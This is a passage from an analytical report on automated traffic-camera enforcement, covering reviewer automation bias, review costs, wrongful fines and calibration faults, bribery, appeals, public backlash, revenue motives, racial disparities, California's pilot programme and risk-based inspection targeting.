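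Automation bias may lead reviewers to approve false flags, much as it leads people to follow wrong recommendations. The danger is greater where most flags are correct, because reviewers have more reason to trust the system. At the revenue office, about five in six cases end in a fine, whereas the contractor's staff in Queensland see a system that is wrong 95 per cent of the time. An agency that makes its software more accurate may therefore get less careful reviewers.

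Research on visual search suggests the same. People miss a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, more often when it is rare than when it appears in half the images. The contractor's reviewers may therefore overlook some real offences, which does not harm innocent drivers. When nearly every picture shows an offence, people tend to err by seeing one where there is none.

Experiments with administrative decisions have produced less consistent results. In some, participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that being told the advice comes from a computer may matter less than working conditions, such as the time available, the proportion of flags that are correct and what else is on the screen.

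Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the screens of Dutch parking reviewers often show the plate's history of fines or parking along with the pictures. Past fines don't show whether the driver is unloading a van today, but they could easily influence the decision in a doubtful case. Hiding the history until the reviewer has decided would remove this influence with almost no effort. The authority did not test for automation bias, but a municipality could do so by showing the same pictures to some reviewers with the history and to others without it.

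### What review costs

Individual review of camera fines is cheap. Suppose that Dutch officers spend ten seconds on each of 5.7 million pictures:

5,700,000 × 10 s ÷ 3,600 s/h ≈ 15,800 hours

This would take about ten full-time staff, each working 1,600 hours a year. If an hour costs €50, the total is about €790,000, or 14 cents per fine. Each recipient pays €9 in administrative costs, more than 60 times as much.

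The workload is somewhat larger than this, because officers also look at pictures they reject, which the 5.7 million fines don't include. If they reject one in five, they have to look at 7.1 million pictures, which takes about 12 staff. Breaks, training and supervision add to the workload. Even at two minutes per picture, review would cost only about €1.67 per fine, though the CJIB would then need about 120 reviewers for the 5.7 million fines.

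Spending three seconds on each picture instead of ten would save about seven salaries, or €550,000 a year, which is very little compared with the value of the fines. According to the CJIB, the average speeding fine in 2025 was €79.99, so 5.7 million fines are worth about €456 million.

Phone and seatbelt cameras need more review per fine, since most flags are wrong. At ten seconds per look, Queensland's contractor would need 7,500 hours for its 2.7 million flags, and the two officials at the revenue office would need another 760 hours between them. That is a little over four minutes of human work for each of the 114,000 fines, but about five full-time staff could do all of it. Without the software, people would have had to make all 208.4 million assessments. At the same speed, that would take around 360 staff, or somewhat fewer if one look at a photograph were enough to check for both a phone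 and a seatbelt.

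## Wrongful tickets, calibration faults and corruption

Even careful reviewers approve some wrongful fines, because a photograph does not show whether the radar misread the speed or the camera applied the wrong limit. How a wrongful fine is discovered depends on what caused it.

| Cause | How it shows itself | Who tends to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty measurement | Errors pile up at certain devices | Someone who compares the reading with the photographs |
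| Wrong limit or signal timing | The reading is right but the rule is wrong | A driver who remembers the sign |
| Misread plate or object | The photograph contradicts the fine | Anyone who looks at it properly |
| Wrong record or missing approval | The paperwork contradicts the fine | A clerk or a lawyer |
| Dishonest contract | Each fine may look correct | A journalist, auditor or insider |

### Baltimore's radar cameras

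Baltimore issued about 700,000 speed-camera tickets in the 2012 fiscal year, at $40 each. Xerox State and Local Solutions ran the 83 cameras, and city officials said the error rate was below 0.25 per cent. The Baltimore Sun then documented false readings at seven cameras, and one ticket had gone to a car stopped at a red light.

Xerox admitted in December 2012 that five cameras had an error rate of 5.2 per cent. The cameras had produced at least 15,000 tickets, according to *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*. If the rate is a share of tickets, about 780 were wrong. The article describes the rate as one in 20 passing vehicles, which is hard to believe because 300,000 passing vehicles would then have produced 15,000 wrong tickets.

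The city hired a consultant, URS, to check Xerox's work. Broadwater and Calvert (2014) reported in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* that URS examined nearly 1,000 tickets from 37 of the cameras on one random day in 2012. It could vouch for about 64 per cent of them. More than 10 per cent were wrong and another 26 per cent were questionable. At the worst camera, 58 per cent of the tickets were wrong.

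If 10 per cent of the year's tickets were wrong, drivers received 70,000 wrongful tickets worth $2.8 million. If all the questionable tickets were wrong too, the total was about 250,000. Both figures are uncertain because the errors were unevenly spread. Of the 37 cameras URS examined, 12 had no errors and 13 had double-digit error rates, so the citywide estimate depends heavily on which cameras were chosen. The rates for individual cameras are also rough, because URS reviewed an average of only 27 tickets from each.

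The city received these results in April 2013 and switched off the whole programme within a week. By then another company, Brekford, was running it but had been unable to get Xerox's equipment to work. The city refunded tickets that it considered obviously wrong but kept the audit secret, citing a settlement in which it had agreed to pay Xerox $2.3 million for old invoices. After the Sun obtained the results, the mayor's office called the audit "inconclusive", according to WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials*. That is a fair description of the citywide rate, but it does not explain why the city kept quiet about cameras that were wrong around half the time.

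Ireland had a smaller case of the same kind. The state auditor found that faults in two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, and drivers had penalty points removed (Cunningham, 2026, in *C&AG*).

### When the limit is wrong

Even an accurate camera produces wrongful fines if someone enters the wrong speed limit. This happened with a camera on Baltimore's Cold Spring Lane, and about 6,000 tickets were voided, according to The Recycler's *Xerox traffic cameras issue incorrect speeding tickets* (2013).

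Variable limits make the problem harder, because the camera has to match an electronic sign. In December 2025 National Highways, the state-owned company that runs England's motorways, disclosed that some cameras had been out of sync with their signs. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), a note by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives the example of a driver doing 40 miles an hour under a limit of 40 who speeds up when the sign changes to 50, but is recorded as speeding because the camera still applies the old limit. The delay was about ten seconds and affected 154 of 400 cameras, according to Winn Solicitors' *Faulty Cameras Could See Thousands of Drivers Reprieved* (2025). Toth (2025), in *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers wrongly fined*, traces the fault to a software update.

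National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) reports about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million on the affected roads. That rate, 0.04 per cent, is far below Baltimore's, and it helps to explain why the fault lasted so long. The 154 cameras each averaged about one wrong activation every three or four months, so no single camera would have stood out. The fault surfaced because one driver on the M5 motorway challenged a speeding offence. National Highways reported that case to the transport department on 10 September 2025, and ministers learned on 13 October that the problem was national, according to Highways Magazine.

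The police dropped far more cases than the fault had affected. GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* reports that more than 36,000 cases were dropped across 22 police areas. Irwin Mitchell describes these as cancelled speed awareness courses, which some drivers take instead of a penalty. Even if all 2,650 wrong activations were among them, more than 33,000 of these drivers had been speeding. National Highways promised to refund those wrongly penalised and remove their points, and later extended its review to cases from 2019, according to Sky News.

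Signal timing can have the same effect at a red-light camera. In 2014 Chicago began ticketing drivers at junctions where the amber light had lasted 2.9 seconds, when it had previously required 3. The city's inspector general attributed about 77,000 extra tickets, worth $7.7 million, to the change.

### Misread plates and objects

In 2021 a driver in Surrey received a fine for using a bus lane in Bath, a city he had not visited. The camera had photographed a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with the word "KNITTER" on it, and the software had read the word as the driver's number plate, KN19TER. The council cancelled the fine. Errors like this are the easiest to correct because the photograph shows the mistake.

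Phone-detection cameras have also led to fines that were later dropped or dismissed. *Lawyer warns AI traffic camera errors on the rise* (Varcoe, 2026) describes a driver in New South Wales whom the state fined about A$400 for holding a sunglasses case. He asked for a review and sent photographs of the case and his phone holder, and the state dropped the fine. *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court* (Cardinal, 2026) reports another New South Wales case, in which the driver's phone was in a cradle on the steering wheel. The court dismissed the A$410 fine because the prosecution could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver was touching the phone.

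A widely repeated figure for such mistakes is much less reliable. In *Aussies using AI loophole to beat huge fines*, McCowen (2026) writes, without naming a dataset, that New South Wales had to scrap 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5 per cent of the total, because the technology had wrongly flagged drivers. That share implies about 156,000 phone fines that year, which is plausible because NRMA, a motoring organisation, counts more than 102,000 from January to July. It is less clear that wrong flags were the cause. McCowen also calls 15 per cent of the state's seatbelt detections inaccurate, but WhichCar explains that reviewers rejected those flags before anyone was sent a fine. The 8,569 may also be a count of rejected flags, or it may include fines that the state withdrew out of leniency. Probably few were withdrawn because the driver had a clean record, since phone offences are generally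 not eligible for that kind of caution under NSW Government's *Request a review of your fine*.

Transport for NSW has proposed letting the software issue these fines without a human check, WhichCar reports, though the state government had not yet considered the idea. Under the proposal, every flag that reviewers now reject would become a fine.

Victoria's review process is better documented. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) shows that of every 1,000 vehicles photographed, the software flagged 147, the contractor's reviewers passed 7 to the police, and the police fined 6. Two reviewers judge each remaining picture independently, and a team leader settles disagreements. The police use the same team and procedures for their other camera fines, so Victoria no longer belongs among the programmes whose review process is undescribed. Removing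 it lowers the upper bound on unreviewed fines in those programmes from about 2.5 million a year to 1.2 million.

In Western Australia, the state cancelled fines even where the software and the reviewers may have been right. Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that in the first six months drivers appealed against 3,381 of more than 53,000 seatbelt fines, and that the state cancelled about 60 per cent of those. By September 2026 it had overturned about 5,700 of 81,000, according to WhichCar. Police had trouble proving that drivers knew a passenger's belt was out of place. A child may have slipped the strap under an arm for a moment, and the camera cannot show whether the driver noticed.

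### Wrong records and missing approvals

Some penalties are wrong even though the driver did what the picture shows. In 2023 a design fault in Queensland's system gave 1,842 drivers double penalty points for seatbelt offences, according to Information Age. The fault led to 626 wrongful licence suspensions, CarExpert reports. In Canberra, software that failed to account for the leap year put the wrong date on almost 600 notices in early 2020, according to My Gungahlin (2021). The government insisted the notices were valid until a driver won in court. By one count reported in The Canberra Times, drivers had paid or were paying 361 of them, and the authorities had withdrawn only 109.

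In 2026, after issuing about 13,000 seatbelt fines, Canberra officials discovered that the legal document authorising the city's cameras covered phone use but not seatbelts. They have since corrected the document, and the ACT Government now lists a seatbelt detection system by name.

Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, cancelled a fine on similar grounds in April 2024. A camera near Treviso had recorded a car at 97 km/h where the limit was 90. The highway code requires a "homologated" device, but the ministry had only "approved" this one, and had long treated the two procedures as equivalent. The court held that they are different, as it has again in later cases, so the fine could be cancelled without proof that the reading was wrong.

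Refund rules for such mistakes vary. Canberra's officials treat about 6,500 paid seatbelt fines as settled and let the penalty points stand, which rewards drivers who did not pay. South Australia's rules are fairer on this point. Under South Australia Police's *Local Policy, Withdrawing Expiation Notices* (2021), the police may withdraw a fine after payment, but must then refund it.

### Bribes and payment per ticket

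Redflex, an Australian-owned camera company, won Chicago's red-light contract in 2003 with the help of John Bills, the city official who managed the programme. The company paid him for years in cash, holidays and other benefits, including a condominium in Arizona. Some of the money went through a friend of his who worked for Redflex and earned a bonus when the city added cameras. The Chicago Tribune exposed the relationship in 2012. A jury convicted Bills in 2016 and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Redflex's former American chief executive pleaded guilty, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay the city $20 million.

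The bribery casts doubt on whether Chicago needed so many cameras, though it does not show that any particular ticket was wrong. An official who profits from a contractor's growth is also unlikely to look hard for its mistakes.

A legal contract can create a milder version of this problem if it pays the company for each ticket, because a wrong ticket then earns as much as a correct one. CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014) treated the camera programme's troubles as a contracting failure. Maryland changed its law that year to ban per-ticket fees and make contractors liable for damages if more than 5 per cent of a year's tickets are wrong. A flat fee removes the incentive to issue more tickets, but the agency still needs its own figures. In Victoria, the auditors found that the department accepted some of the contractor's performance data without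 verifying them.

### Testing the device

Enforcement devices undergo two kinds of test before any dispute arises. For type approval, a laboratory tests a sample of a model and the authority approves the design. For calibration, a technician compares each device with a reference at fixed intervals, often once a year. Neither test reveals a wrong speed limit entered afterwards. The English cameras also show why an agency should test the camera and the sign together after every software update.

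A camera test has to resemble the offence the camera detects. South Australian police used to test red-light cameras by driving through a green light. The state's Supreme Court found a fine invalid for that reason, and the police had to retest all 134 of Adelaide's cameras by driving through on red, according to The Canberra Times. They withdrew unpaid fines issued before the new tests. In November 2026 the same force withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth A$4.7 million because of a "non-compliance issue" with its mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026).

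Photographs allow a second measurement. If a camera takes two pictures half a second apart and the car has moved 9 metres against the road markings, its speed was

9 m ÷ 0.5 s × 3.6 = 64.8 km/h

An error of half a metre in the distance changes the calculated speed by 3.6 km/h. The check is therefore too rough to replace the radar, but it would immediately identify a ticket wrongly issued to a stationary car. Software could run the check on every case before a reviewer sees it.

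Drivers who want to challenge a reading further need the raw data, the individual measurements from which the device calculated the speed. German courts normally accept a reading from an approved and calibrated device unless the driver raises specific doubts, which is hard to do without seeing the data. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for a driver who faced a fine and a one-month driving ban. The authorities had refused the driver access to measurement records outside the case file, and the court held that a fair trial in principle includes such access if the driver asks in time and the records are relevant to the defence. The ruling covers only data that exist, and in 2023 the court dismissed as inadmissible a complaint from a driver who argued that devices must store raw data.

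For a phone or seatbelt classifier, the equivalent of raw data is a sample of pictures, including ones the software rejected. Victoria's regulations allow officials to keep these pictures for up to six months for monitoring. The department used them to test the software's accuracy but broke the privacy rules by keeping some for too long.

Independent inspectors can find problems that individual drivers cannot. From 2012 Victoria had a Road Safety Camera Commissioner, who investigated complaints and reviewed the cameras' accuracy. In October 2022 the commissioner judged a 40 km/h stretch of the Nepean Highway confusing, which helped to overturn thousands of fines, according to Zachariah, in *Speed camera commissioner role axed by Victorian Government*. Testing the camera would not have revealed that problem. Parliament abolished the post in March 2026. The Victorian Government's *Road safety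 camera system oversight* gives the reason that the system had matured, and says the justice department now handles oversight. The department also runs the cameras, so it now handles complaints about its own work. It does commission independent reviews, and the auditor-general can still examine the system, as the 2026 audit shows.

### What appeals can and cannot reveal

In 2023 people appealed against just over 6 per cent of Dutch traffic fines, and the prosecution service annulled a third of those, according to de Wilde and Nauta. Fewer than 1 per cent of fines reached a judge. Out of 1,000 fines, about 60 led to an appeal and 20 were annulled. As with parking fines, the appeals don't show whether the other 940 were correct. The table is based on the assumption that all 20 annulled fines were wrong and the 40 upheld ones were right.

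| Assumed share of wrong fines among the 940 | Wrong fines per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 29 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 67 | 6.7% |
| One third, as among the appeals | 333 | 33% |

The last row is not credible, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the Dutch figures are compatible with any of the first three rows. The 2 per cent figure is not a firm minimum, because an annulled fine may have been correct when the authority issued it, for example where a rental company later names its customer.

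The success rate of appeals means little by itself. Drivers in Western Australia appealed against 6.4 per cent of seatbelt fines, almost the same share as in the Netherlands, but won 60 per cent of their appeals, compared with a third in the Netherlands. The gap may reflect more mistaken fines, more lenient officials or a legal defence that fits many cases.

Dutch officials could better estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of uncontested fines. They already make such checks when they handle an appeal, looking at whether the fine was justified even on points the driver did not raise. If they checked 1,000 uncontested fines and found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2 per cent, give or take about 0.9 points. The checks would still miss faults that leave no trace in the file, such as a sign that changed ten seconds before the camera did.

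Appeals are more useful as a warning of faults. One challenge on the M5 uncovered a fault at 154 cameras, but only because somebody asked why the driver's account differed from the camera's record. An agency could also count appeals per 1,000 fines at each camera and test the cameras with unusually high rates. That might have identified Baltimore's worst cameras early. Appeals are a less reliable sign of faults in the Netherlands, where professional representatives often submit some 15 standard objections, including that the device did not meet the legal requirements. Officials answer that objection by sending the device's test documents.

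### The price of not reacting

Dutch surcharges triple a fine in two steps if the driver neither pays nor appeals. A driver wrongly fined €430 for holding a phone would then owe €1,290, before administrative costs.

About 84 per cent of Dutch fines are paid on time, according to DutchNews.nl's *Traffic fines have become excessive*, and the CJIB eventually collects 93 per cent. The surcharges therefore fall on a minority, some of them unable to pay and others unwilling. De Wilde and Nauta conclude that the surcharges add needlessly to the debts of vulnerable groups. Payment plans, now available for amounts from €75, help people who contact the CJIB. Albert Hazelhoff, the agency's outgoing head, called the surcharges "out of all proportion" and proposed lowering them or sending a single reminder with one increase. A single 50 per cent increase would limit the phone fine to €645.

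## Public opposition, revenue and the withdrawal of camera programmes

Voters, legislatures and vandals have stopped camera programmes, often while the cameras were measuring correctly. Opponents usually complain that cameras exist to raise money, and some add that the fines fall hardest on poor or Black neighbourhoods. Evidence supports both complaints, though its strength varies from place to place.

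### Referendums, bans and sabotage

Houston, Texas, began installing red-light cameras in 2006 and eventually had them at 66 junctions. In November 2010 residents voted to remove them. A federal judge later struck down the referendum and the city switched the cameras back on, according to Insurance Journal's *Study* (2011). The cameras eventually came down, but *Lesson from Houston* (Brasuell, 2014) reports that the city also went to court with the camera company over the broken contract. Voters have more control over a programme if the contract lets the city leave early.

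In 2019 the Texas legislature banned red-light cameras throughout the state, including in Austin. Police there reported that crashes at nine camera locations had fallen by 40 per cent since 2013, according to Streetsblog (2019), a site that campaigns for safer streets.

A 2017 Ontario law let cities use speed cameras in school zones and other designated safety zones, and Toronto had 150 by 2025. SeekYourSounds reports that by early September of that year, vandals had cut down pole-mounted cameras in the city 29 times, including the one on Parkside Drive seven times. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, began campaigning against the cameras in earnest after 17 were cut down in two days. Toronto Life's *Speeding has increased by over 200 per cent on Parkside Drive* reports that he called them "a cash grab" and preferred speed bumps, roundabouts and large signs. In October, 22 mayors and municipal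 officials wrote to the province opposing a ban, according to The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed* (2026), but the province repealed the cities' authority, effective 14 November 2025.

Most drivers may have disagreed with the ban. York Region's *Data shows Automated Speed Enforcement making a difference on Regional roads* cites a survey by the motoring association CAA, published that July, in which 73 per cent of Ontario drivers supported cameras in places such as school zones. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, has found approval of 62 to 77 per cent. But those figures come from communities where the institute considers the cameras effective, so they exclude places where a programme went badly. People who approve of cameras near schools may also vote against cameras on their own route to work.

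In France, a determined minority disabled much of the speed camera network through vandalism, without winning a vote. Attacks on cameras began in July 2018, when the government cut the speed limit on country roads from 90 to 80 km/h. They multiplied that autumn with the yellow-vest protests, which had started over fuel taxes. By December, 250 of the country's 3,275 cameras were beyond repair and 1,500 no longer worked, according to The Independent's *Gilets jaunes protesters 'destroy over half of speed cameras' in France*. Ministers at one point said vandals had attacked around 80 per cent of fixed cameras, The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019) reports. The planning blog Viewpoint Vancouver (2019) gives official estimates of €50 million for repairs and €500 million in lost fines. The state rebuilt the network, but since the end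 of 2019 it has allowed *départements* to restore the 90 km/h limit on their own roads.

Sabotage elsewhere has been less effective. In northern Italy, a person the press called Fleximan, after the Italian word for an angle grinder, cut down a series of speed cameras in 2023 and early 2024. In London, opponents of the Ultra Low Emission Zone cut cables and stole cameras when the zone expanded to the whole city in August 2023. The zone remained in force, and the mayor who had expanded it won re-election in May 2024.

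### Speeds and crashes after removal

The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares readings from the city's speed cameras before they were banned with three-day speed studies at 104 of the same sites afterwards. The speed that 85 per cent of vehicles did not exceed rose by an average of 4.8 km/h, and the share of vehicles travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit quadrupled.

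| Speed limit | Locations | At least 11 km/h over, with cameras | At least 11 km/h over, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 2.0% | 8.1% |

The change in how speeds were measured explains little of this, because the two methods differed by less than 1 km/h where staff could run both. The city had no comparison streets, so other factors could have contributed, but speeds rose at 101 of the 104 locations (CP24, 2026). Toronto Metropolitan University (2025) and the Hospital for Sick Children had already found the same pattern on a smaller scale in the city's school zones, where speeding fell by 45 per cent while a camera was present and returned to its old level once the camera left. Drivers were apparently responding to the camera, and few had formed a habit of driving more slowly.

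Other Ontario cities report similar increases in speeding. On Katimavik Road in Ottawa, the share of drivers who speed rose from 14 to 80 per cent, according to Insurance Business' *Is Doug Ford driving up car insurance premiums?*. Brampton has left its 185 cameras in place to record speeds without issuing tickets, so it can compare speeds over time on the same streets with the same devices, which Toronto could not do.

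It is too early to say whether road deaths in Toronto have risen since its camera programme ended. The city had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site.

The French death figures are also weaker evidence than officials suggested. In February 2019, 253 people died on the roads of mainland France, 37 more than a year earlier, and the road safety department blamed the damaged cameras, according to the Oman Observer's *‘Yellow vests’ blamed for spike in French road deaths* (2019). But with about 235 deaths expected each February and no change in the underlying risk, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eleven. The month was also unusually sunny. Laurent Carnis, a road safety researcher quoted by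 The Connexion, had no doubt that the destruction had done harm, but thought that measuring it would require accounting for all such factors. The evidence on speed is more direct, since some damaged cameras could still measure it and reportedly recorded four times as many violations in December 2018.

The best evidence on red-light cameras comes from Houston, where a referendum removed all the cameras at once, so recent crash records did not influence which junctions lost them. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*, used 12 years of police records to compare the camera junctions with others in the city, before and after the vote. After the cameras were removed, side-on collisions rose by about 26 per cent and all other collisions fell by 19 per cent. Morel (2020), in *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras*, explains that some drivers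 brake hard to avoid a ticket and the car behind runs into them. Side-on collisions were the smaller group, so the total number of collisions hardly changed, and injuries hardly changed either.

Two other estimates for Houston favour the cameras. Police figures showed that crashes at the former camera junctions more than doubled after the removal, but they include no comparison with other junctions. In *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, Stein estimated a reduction of almost 30 per cent at junctions with a single camera. That estimate is for the installation of the cameras, and Gallagher and Fisher argue that regression to the mean makes such estimates too high. Their own result reportedly influenced the Texas ban, but it is a poor argument against speed cameras because it depends on drivers having to choose between stopping suddenly and running a light.

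### The charge that cameras exist for money

The sums are large, but the published figures count different things. The table uses *D.C. Tops Nation in Speed Camera Fines With $257.8 Million in Tickets* (Brown, 2026) for Washington, *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds* (Rossi, 2026) for Chicago, and *France expects to collect €2.3billion in traffic fines in 2026* (Lilley, 2026) for France.

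| Place and year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C., 2025 | $257.8 million | Camera fines issued, whether or not drivers paid |
| Chicago, 2025 | $64.2 million | Revenue from speed cameras |
| France, 2026 | €2.3 billion | Expected revenue from all traffic fines |

Washington's camera fines total about $370 for each of its roughly 700,000 residents, the highest rate in the country. Many of the drivers fined live in Maryland or Virginia and cannot vote in the city's elections. Residents do not have the final say either, because Congress, where they have no voting member, can overturn the city's laws.

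High revenue from fines does not prove that an agency runs cameras to raise money, because a city with many dangerous drivers would also collect a lot. The agency's response when drivers slow down is better evidence. If the cameras work, violations and revenue both fall, as in York Region, north of Toronto, where penalties dropped by 35 per cent in the first part of 2025. An agency that wants to keep its income must then add cameras, lower the speed that triggers a fine or raise the fine.

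In Chicago, Mayor Lori Lightfoot lowered the threshold for a ticket to 6 miles an hour over the limit. Her successor, Brandon Johnson, campaigned against the cameras in 2023 but added 50 in 2025, after three years of falling ticket numbers. The number of tickets rose by nearly 26 per cent, to about 653,000. Of these, 81 per cent were for driving 6 to 10 miles an hour over the limit, and New York would have fined hardly any of those drivers. Both steps may have been meant to improve safety, but the city had also forecast $11.4 million in extra revenue. It got $4.6 million, according to Rossi, who writes for Illinois Policy, a free-market group that opposes the cameras.

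At $35 for the lower band and $100 for the higher one, the 2025 tickets were worth about $31 million, less than half of the revenue the city collected. Late penalties and payments of older debts could account for the difference. If so, the programme earns more from people who pay late than from the fines themselves.

The Dutch government openly raised fines to increase revenue. Standard fines under the Wahv rose by 223 per cent between 1994 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by 71 per cent, according to de Wilde and Nauta. The same offence therefore cost nearly twice as much in real terms. The true rise may be 233 per cent, since fines were 203 per cent above their 1994 level in 2023 and then rose by another 10 per cent. Ministers added four increases, in 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2024, to balance the national budget. Undoing them would cut fines by 30 per cent and cost up to €300 million a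 year.

The lower house of parliament passed a motion for lower fines, but in April 2024 the justice minister declined to carry it out because she could not find the money elsewhere. The motion was not binding because ministers set the amounts by decree. In 2025 an appeal court found that the latest increase was not a misuse of power. De Wilde and Nauta disagree with the ruling. They compare the practice to disguised taxation and suggest that ministers should have to put planned increases to parliament first. The increases apply equally to fines that police officers issue, so they do not show that the authorities place cameras where they will earn most.

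Similar complaints have arisen in Florida, which recently allowed cameras in school zones. WNYC's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* describes a retired sheriff's employee who received two tickets in the middle of the day, when the children were in class. Restricting the cameras to the hours when children arrive and leave would address that complaint while still largely serving the programme's stated purpose. In July 2026 the Federal Highway Administration removed speed cameras from its list of proven safety measures, as part of a review to match the Trump administration's priorities. The removal deprives cities of an official endorsement but does not ban any cameras.

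### Who pays

ProPublica found that households in Chicago's mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas between 2015 and 2019. The city had spread its cameras fairly evenly, so their number in each area does not explain the gap. Road design seems to explain part of it, because Black and Hispanic areas have more wide, multi-lane streets that ProPublica says encourage speeding. Cameras further from a motorway also issue fewer tickets, according to a University of Illinois Chicago study summarised in the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*.

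Police stops in the city are much more racially skewed than camera tickets. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used mobile phone location data to estimate who drives on each road. On a road with equal numbers of Black and white drivers, Black drivers would account for about 70 per cent of police stops but 54 per cent of camera tickets, according to NBC Chicago. Police record the race of drivers they stop, but the researchers had to infer the race of drivers ticketed by camera from the neighbourhood where the city sent each ticket. They also did not examine drivers' ages, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*.

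These findings are compatible because ProPublica counted tickets per household, while Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the drivers on the road. A neighbourhood beside a fast six-lane street can receive twice as many tickets per household even if the camera treats every passing driver alike. In that case, narrowing the street would help more than moving the camera.

Police bias in Chicago may not be typical of other cities. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compares police stops for speeding with how fast people actually drove in ten American cities. On average, areas with more non-white residents had more stops than driving behaviour would predict. The disparity was large in Mesa, Arizona, but was reversed in Houston. Replacing police stops with cameras would therefore reduce racial disparities much more in some cities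 than in others.

Late penalties also make flat fines more unequal. In the University of Illinois Chicago study, nearly half of low-income residents' tickets incurred late fees or other penalties, compared with 17 per cent for upper-income drivers, according to Illinois Policy's *Lightfoot admits speed cameras hurt low-income Chicagoans more*. These penalties can raise a $35 ticket to $85 and a $100 ticket to $244. Miami and Rochester, New York, ended their red-light camera programmes because of concern about the burden on poor areas, according to Johnson (2022) in *'Race-Neutral' Traffic Cameras May Not Actually Be 'Race-Neutral'*.

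### California's pilot

California's legislature tried to meet these objections in advance. Its *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) allows speed cameras in six cities, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, until 1 January 2032. Each city must run a 30-day information campaign before enforcement starts and send only warnings for the first 60 days. It must also write a use policy and an impact report with the help of groups concerned with racial equity, privacy and economic justice. The cameras may photograph only the rear of the car, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

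The registered owner pays a civil penalty and gets no licence points, as California DMV's *Speed Safety System Pilot Program* (2023) explains. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *California AB-645 Vehicles* lists the amounts:

| Speed over the limit | Fine | With 50% discount | With 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 mph, first offence | Warning | – | – |
| 11–15 mph, second offence | $50 | $25 | $10 |
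| 16–25 mph | $100 | $50 | $20 |
| 26 mph or more | $200 | $100 | $40 |

The penalty for driving at 100 miles an hour or more is $500. People with incomes below 250 per cent of the poverty level get a 50 per cent discount, and the poorest get 80 per cent off.

Cities must spend camera revenue on making the streets where they issued the tickets safer. This removes the temptation to use fines to fill a general budget, but services can also come to depend on earmarked money. Toronto used camera revenue to pay for school crossing guards (C$31.2 million) and 18 traffic officers (C$3.9 million). When the camera programme ended, the city asked the province to cover both. Spending such income on speed bumps is less risky than spending it on salaries, because speed bumps stay in place after the fines stop.

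The civil liberties group ACLU California Action, Black Lives Matter California and the Teamsters union opposed the bill despite its safeguards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The legislature has nevertheless extended camera enforcement before the pilot ends, first to the coast road in Malibu and then, through the California Legislature's *AB 289* (2025), to roadworks on state highways. Opponents in California still have an advantage over those in Ontario, who needed a new law to stop the cameras, because the six cities' authority will expire in 2032 unless the legislature votes to renew it.

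## Choosing which premises to inspect

Inspectors can visit only some of the premises they are responsible for. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food businesses. *Predictive Models for Food Code Violations* (2020) explains that many health departments set inspection priorities by broad risk classes, often based on whether a kitchen uses hazardous processes.

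An agency that wants a finer ranking has to choose an outcome to predict, collect past records, fit a model to them and sort the premises by risk score. It then has to decide how many visits to make and whether inspectors may depart from the list.

### Violations found or harm prevented

Most agencies predict what their inspectors will record. Chicago's model predicts whether an inspector will cite at least one of 14 critical violations, so a restaurant with one counts the same as a restaurant with five. Boston assigns one point for a minor violation such as standing water, two for a more serious one, and five for a risk of food-borne illness such as poor refrigeration, so a kitchen with five minor building defects scores the same as one with a broken fridge.

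Inspection records also reflect the inspector's habits. Inspectors cite 3.2 per cent fewer violations with each further visit in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. A kitchen usually inspected late in an inspector's day therefore looks cleaner on file than it is, and a model trained on these records will underestimate its risk.

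Fire services and workplace inspectorates can predict harm more directly, because fires and injuries happen whether or not an inspector has visited. But inspecting the premises with the most harm does not always prevent the most harm. Suppose one factory is likely to have 40 serious injuries over five years and a visit would prevent 5 per cent of them, while another is likely to have 20 and a visit would prevent 15 per cent. Visiting the second factory would prevent three injuries, one more than visiting the first.

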